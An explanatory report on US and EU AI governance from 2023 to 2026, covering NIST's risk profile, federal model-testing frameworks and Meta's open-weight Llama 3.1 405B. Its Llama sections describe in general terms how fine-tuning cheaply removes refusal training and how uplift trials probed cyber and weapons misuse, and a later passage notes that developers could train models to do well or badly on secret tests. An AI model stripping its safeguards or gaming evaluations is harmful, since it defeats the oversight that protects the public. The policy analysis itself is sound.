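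Dioptra is free software for testing models. A user loads a model, chooses a type of attack, such as slightly altered images or corrupted training data, and measures how far the model's performance falls. NIST said agencies and smaller companies could use it to check developers' claims about their products, and action MS-2.3-004 gives it as an example of a suitable test environment. The results cover only the attacks the user tried, so a good score doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

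Also on 26 July, the White House announced that Apple had joined the voluntary commitments that fifteen other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made in 2023. The companies had promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and help users recognise AI-generated content. The commitments were not legally binding, and the White House could not penalise a company that broke them.

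### What repeal removed

President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as the platform had promised. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

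The revocation ended companies' duty to report on powerful models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never completed the rule. An unnamed source at a technology trade association, quoted in the Defense One article, had said that, apart from this reporting, repeal would probably be "inconsequential" because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. The source underestimated the review, which extended to guidance that agencies had already issued. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden-era rules on agencies' own use of AI. The new rules dropped much of the language on equity but still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, so Brody's fear that agencies would be flying blind came only partly true.

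NIST's documents were harder to repeal because they were never binding. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its Risk Management Framework. That instruction applied to the 2023 framework on which the profile is based, but the profile covers closely related subjects under information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The profile on NIST's website still has its July 2024 wording, including the references to Biden's order, and there is no sign of a revised edition.

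Texas has given the profile some legal weight. Under the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can use substantial compliance with the profile as part of its defence. AI 800-1 has had less success, and its second draft does not appear to have led to a final version.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He also directed the centre to focus on foreign AI systems and on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI kept the institute's task of testing American models by agreement, which the institute had begun in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic.

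NIST's vocabulary changed again in the autumn of 2026 because of an order that Trump signed in September. The order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. On 9 November, NIST's bulletin *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft "Super Intelligence (SI)" report on attacks against machine-learning systems and invited comments until 18 December.

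Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. NIST's draft covers the security of AI systems in general, including agents, so the new label doesn't indicate how capable those systems are. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### Federal testing returns in 2026

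In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first. Later that month the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an executive order on the subject, then abruptly postponed the ceremony. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

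The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about protecting computer networks. It gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also gave them 60 days to set up two arrangements for new models, one of which is a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

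The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government then choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find and fix weaknesses early. The order sets no waiting period before public release. Trump also specified that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

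The White House finished the framework on time at the start of August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official would not tell reporters which measures the government would use or how it would report results. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three sources who said only participating companies would see the details. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, when Adam Conner wrote about it in Lawfare.

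Several groups and writers have objected to the secrecy. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that large companies benefit because they have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for "verifiable evidence" instead of "institutional faith".

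The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from them. But officials could publish the rest of the framework, including the procedure, each side's duties and how they report results, without revealing the questions.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), described the order as voluntary in form and as this administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The May agreements make "first" doubtful, but the order brought the NSA and the White House into work that had belonged to a small centre at NIST. It also differs from what Trump's allies drafted in 2024, when they wanted to give industry the role that an intelligence agency now has.

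Biden's reporting duty required companies to submit the results of their own tests. Under the new system officials can examine a model themselves, so in one respect the government can learn more. They also select models by measured ability, which is a better guide to danger than training compute. But the AI Safety Institute already had such access to some models in 2024, so the main changes are the classified threshold and the seniority of the agencies involved.

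The 2026 order did not restore the legal duty, because Trump did not use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used. The framework's threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon, although CAISI may still test for that ability under its own agreements. The framework also does not cover the confabulation, discrimination and privacy risks in NIST's profile. Developers can decline to take part, and outsiders may not know who has declined as long as the framework and its list of participants remain secret.

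## What did the release of Llama 3.1 405B change for governments?

Until July 2024 the most capable language models were closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran them on their own servers, so the companies could cut off an abusive customer or repair a faulty safeguard. On 23 July Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion weights), and the largest performed nearly as well as its closed rivals. In *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model".

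The percentage scores below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024). The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

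Llama 3.1 405B ranked second of the 67 models that the research group Epoch AI tracked at the time, according to the combined index in the group's *Llama 3.1-405B*. It has since dropped to 169th of 248.

### What the licence allowed

The licence, which Hugging Face reproduces on its download page, let anyone use, change and redistribute the models free of charge, including for profit. Developers could also use Llama's output to train other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. But a company needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out. In practice this clause applied to a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

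Meta also banned many uses, including warfare, espionage, weapons development, malware, disinformation and the operation of critical infrastructure. A user who broke the rules could lose the licence and would then have to delete the model.

Because of these terms, critics deny that Llama is open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objects that the licence discriminates against some users and restricts fields of use. Its long-standing definition of open source forbids both. Meta also did not release the training data. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term, and the distinction later had legal consequences in the EU.

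The bans were hard to enforce. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw "no reason to expect" that the conditions would stop people, especially abroad. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an earlier Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but could not switch the tool off. Days later Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama for national security work.

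### Why nobody can take the weights back

Meta can delete its own copy of the weights and ask Hugging Face to do the same, but people who have already downloaded them can keep them and pass them on. However, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, said in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that legal takedown requests have more effect on very large models than on small ones, because very large models usually need commercial data centres. Llama 3.1 405B is such a model. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 810 gigabytes, too much for the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, although Meta also published a compressed version that fits.

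Determined users can get around a model's built-in safeguards. In the last stage of training, the developer teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights with examples of good answers. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them again to undo this, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Users can also trick closed models into answering, but the developers of those models see the attempts and can respond.

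Meta released a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, that checks the model's inputs and outputs. In English, it cut harmful responses by 86 per cent but roughly doubled wrongful refusals. The filter is useful to a company that wants its chatbot to avoid harmful output, but someone who wants such output can run the model without it.

### Above the European line and below the American one

Meta trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion word-pieces, so the usual rule of thumb gives a training compute of:

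6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and well under half of the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order. Training passed the EU threshold after about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the total. A model of this size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

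In the United States, the training run therefore did not trigger the order's duty to report. Training Llama 4 probably would have triggered it. A week after the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that Llama 4 would need almost ten times as much compute as Llama 3. But President Trump revoked the order before Llama 4 came out.

Under the EU's AI Act, the 405B model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the extra duties for such models apply to Meta. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. For other open-source models, it frees providers from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

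The licence matters more for the smaller Llamas. Training the 70-billion-weight model on about 15 trillion word-pieces took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so the model could have qualified for the exemption under a free and open-source licence. In its July 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission wrote that a licence is not free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, as Meta's does above 700 million.

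Meta has until 2 August 2027, three years after the release, to comply with these duties because Llama 3.1 was on the market before August 2025. By then it can document and evaluate the model, but it cannot improve the copies that others hold. Under the guidelines, most people who alter those copies also fall outside the rules. As a rough test, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than it takes to remove a safeguard.

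In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must therefore prove compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned companies that haven't signed the code to expect more requests for information.

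### Did the model help attackers?

Before the release, Meta ran two trials of "uplift", the extra help a model gives compared with the internet alone. The first trial, on cyberattacks, had 62 Meta volunteers, half experienced hackers and half novices. They attempted one simulated attack with internet access only, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama Team found no significant improvement in either group.

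Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have inflated the second result, while a slightly harder second task could have hidden a real benefit. With 31 people in each group, only a fairly large effect could have been distinguished from chance. The team did not publish the completion rates.

The second trial covered chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two, with either no relevant training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack. Control teams used the internet. The others also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on its accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and likelihood of success, across four stages from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Access to the models made no significant difference to the scores, whether the researchers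 analysed all the teams together or separated them by weapon type or model size.

Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk. That was probably right for the July 2024 model, and NTIA reached a similar view of all the models then available. But the Llama Team did not report how many teams took part in the trial or how large an effect it could have missed. It also did not report testing a copy without safeguards, which a serious attacker would use. The trial covered six hours of planning, which is weak evidence about months of laboratory work.

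Meta also let the model attack a vulnerable computer by itself. In 23 attempts it found open ports but never broke in.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg published an essay with the release, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its closed competitors. He was open about Meta's interest, which is that its business does not rely on selling access to models and it does not want to depend on a competitor's model. In Mowshowitz's view, Zuckerberg "abandons any sense of balance". Three of Zuckerberg's arguments bear on what governments should do.

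He argued that open models are safer because many outsiders can examine them. NTIA agreed that open weights let universities and non-profits do safety research that they could not otherwise do. But the comparison with Linux fails when a flaw needs fixing. Linux maintainers publish a correction and responsible users install it. A malicious user of Llama will keep the old version even after a corrected one is released, so scrutiny protects well against accidents but poorly against deliberate misuse.

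On misuse, Zuckerberg argued that power should be widely dispersed. If everyone has similar models, he wrote, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check. This is plausible for spam or fraud, where defenders can run filters at scale, but much less so for biological weapons, because a defender with more computers still has to make and distribute a vaccine. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had urged in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) that the weights of high-risk models be kept from becoming widely available.

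Zuckerberg's third argument was that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies would steal the weights anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had agreed in his essay "Situational Awareness" a month earlier that the laboratories' security was poor, but concluded that they should guard their weights like state secrets. Later events partly support Zuckerberg. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of closed American models and copy their abilities, which did not require the weights. But copying through output takes time and money, and publishing the weights removes that delay.

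### NTIA recommends watching and waiting

In his executive order, Biden had asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open weights. The department's NTIA gathered 332 public comments and answered on 30 July, a week after Meta's release. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. NTIA set three conditions: the risk must exceed that from closed models, exceed that from smaller AI models and other technology such as search engines, and come from future releases, since restrictions cannot undo past ones. If Llama 3.1 can already write a convincing phishing email, a new open model that writes an equally good one adds no marginal risk.

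This keeps regulators from penalizing open models for dangers that exist anyway. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any single one looking serious. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

It proposed a three-step cycle instead of restrictions. The government would first collect evidence through research, audits and tests, especially of closed models, because open ones tend to match them later. It would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds set in advance for each risk, and measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one catching up. Finally, if the risks of a future class of models clearly outweighed the benefits, the government could act, for instance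 by limiting access to the weights.

NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release, when the restriction would no longer work. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

Alan Davidson, who headed the NTIA, said the report took "a more balanced view" than the alarm of a year before (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*). Civil-liberties advocates mostly welcomed the report. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the government had to fund the monitoring soon.

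Some supporters of open models had complaints too. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, in the newsletter From the New World, praised the treatment of biological risk but raised the concern that the passages on bias would politicise AI. It also said the definition of a dual-use model, which required "tens of billions" of weights, had no clear scientific basis. NTIA partly conceded this point, noting that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, too few to meet the definition, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests.

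California's legislature was less willing to wait and passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would not have applied to Llama 3.1 405B but might have applied to a much larger successor. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent the model and altered versions of it from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Meta objected that the bill made developers responsible for what other people did with open models and would discourage their release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger because smaller, specialised models could be just as harmful.

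### Chinese models take the lead

Meta had made the strongest public case for open weights, and it released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. But by July Zuckerberg was writing that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. When Meta launched Muse Spark, its best model, in April 2026, it did not release the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

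The Trump administration, by contrast, called open models strategically valuable in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and hoped they would become a global standard. Republican support for open models predated the plan, as J. D. Vance had backed open-source AI before he became Trump's running mate. The plan also gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The best open-weight models now come from China. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. Meta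 required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements in 2024, and the chairmen warned that some Chinese developers now do much the same.

The chairmen want to confront China and present adoption as Beijing's plan to create dependence, but their evidence on capability is harder to discount. They wrote that an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Two years before that report, Llama 3.1 405B had failed to break into a single vulnerable machine. The chairmen put the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

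*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

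### Was the monitoring ever built?

The US government has done only part of what NTIA wanted. CAISI has tested Chinese open models since 2025, and NIST identified one of Zhipu's as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. NTIA wanted the government to collect this kind of evidence. But the classified cyber threshold in Trump's June 2026 order covers only models that developers volunteer.

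There is no sign that the government also defined a set of risks, with thresholds and a planned response to each. The chairmen's call for systematic evaluation of Chinese models suggests that the existing tests are not systematic enough. The government also did not prepare a power to restrict open weights. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it exempted open ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

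The five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model show how little time policymakers now have, at least for cyberattacks. NTIA had expected open models to catch up "within months or years". Even with a threshold in place, the government would have had to detect the danger, agree on a response and find legal authority for it within those five months. An American ban on releasing weights would not have bound Zhipu, so the chairmen propose to control where Americans use Chinese models. That could protect a federal agency from a flawed or hostile model but would not stop a criminal from downloading one.
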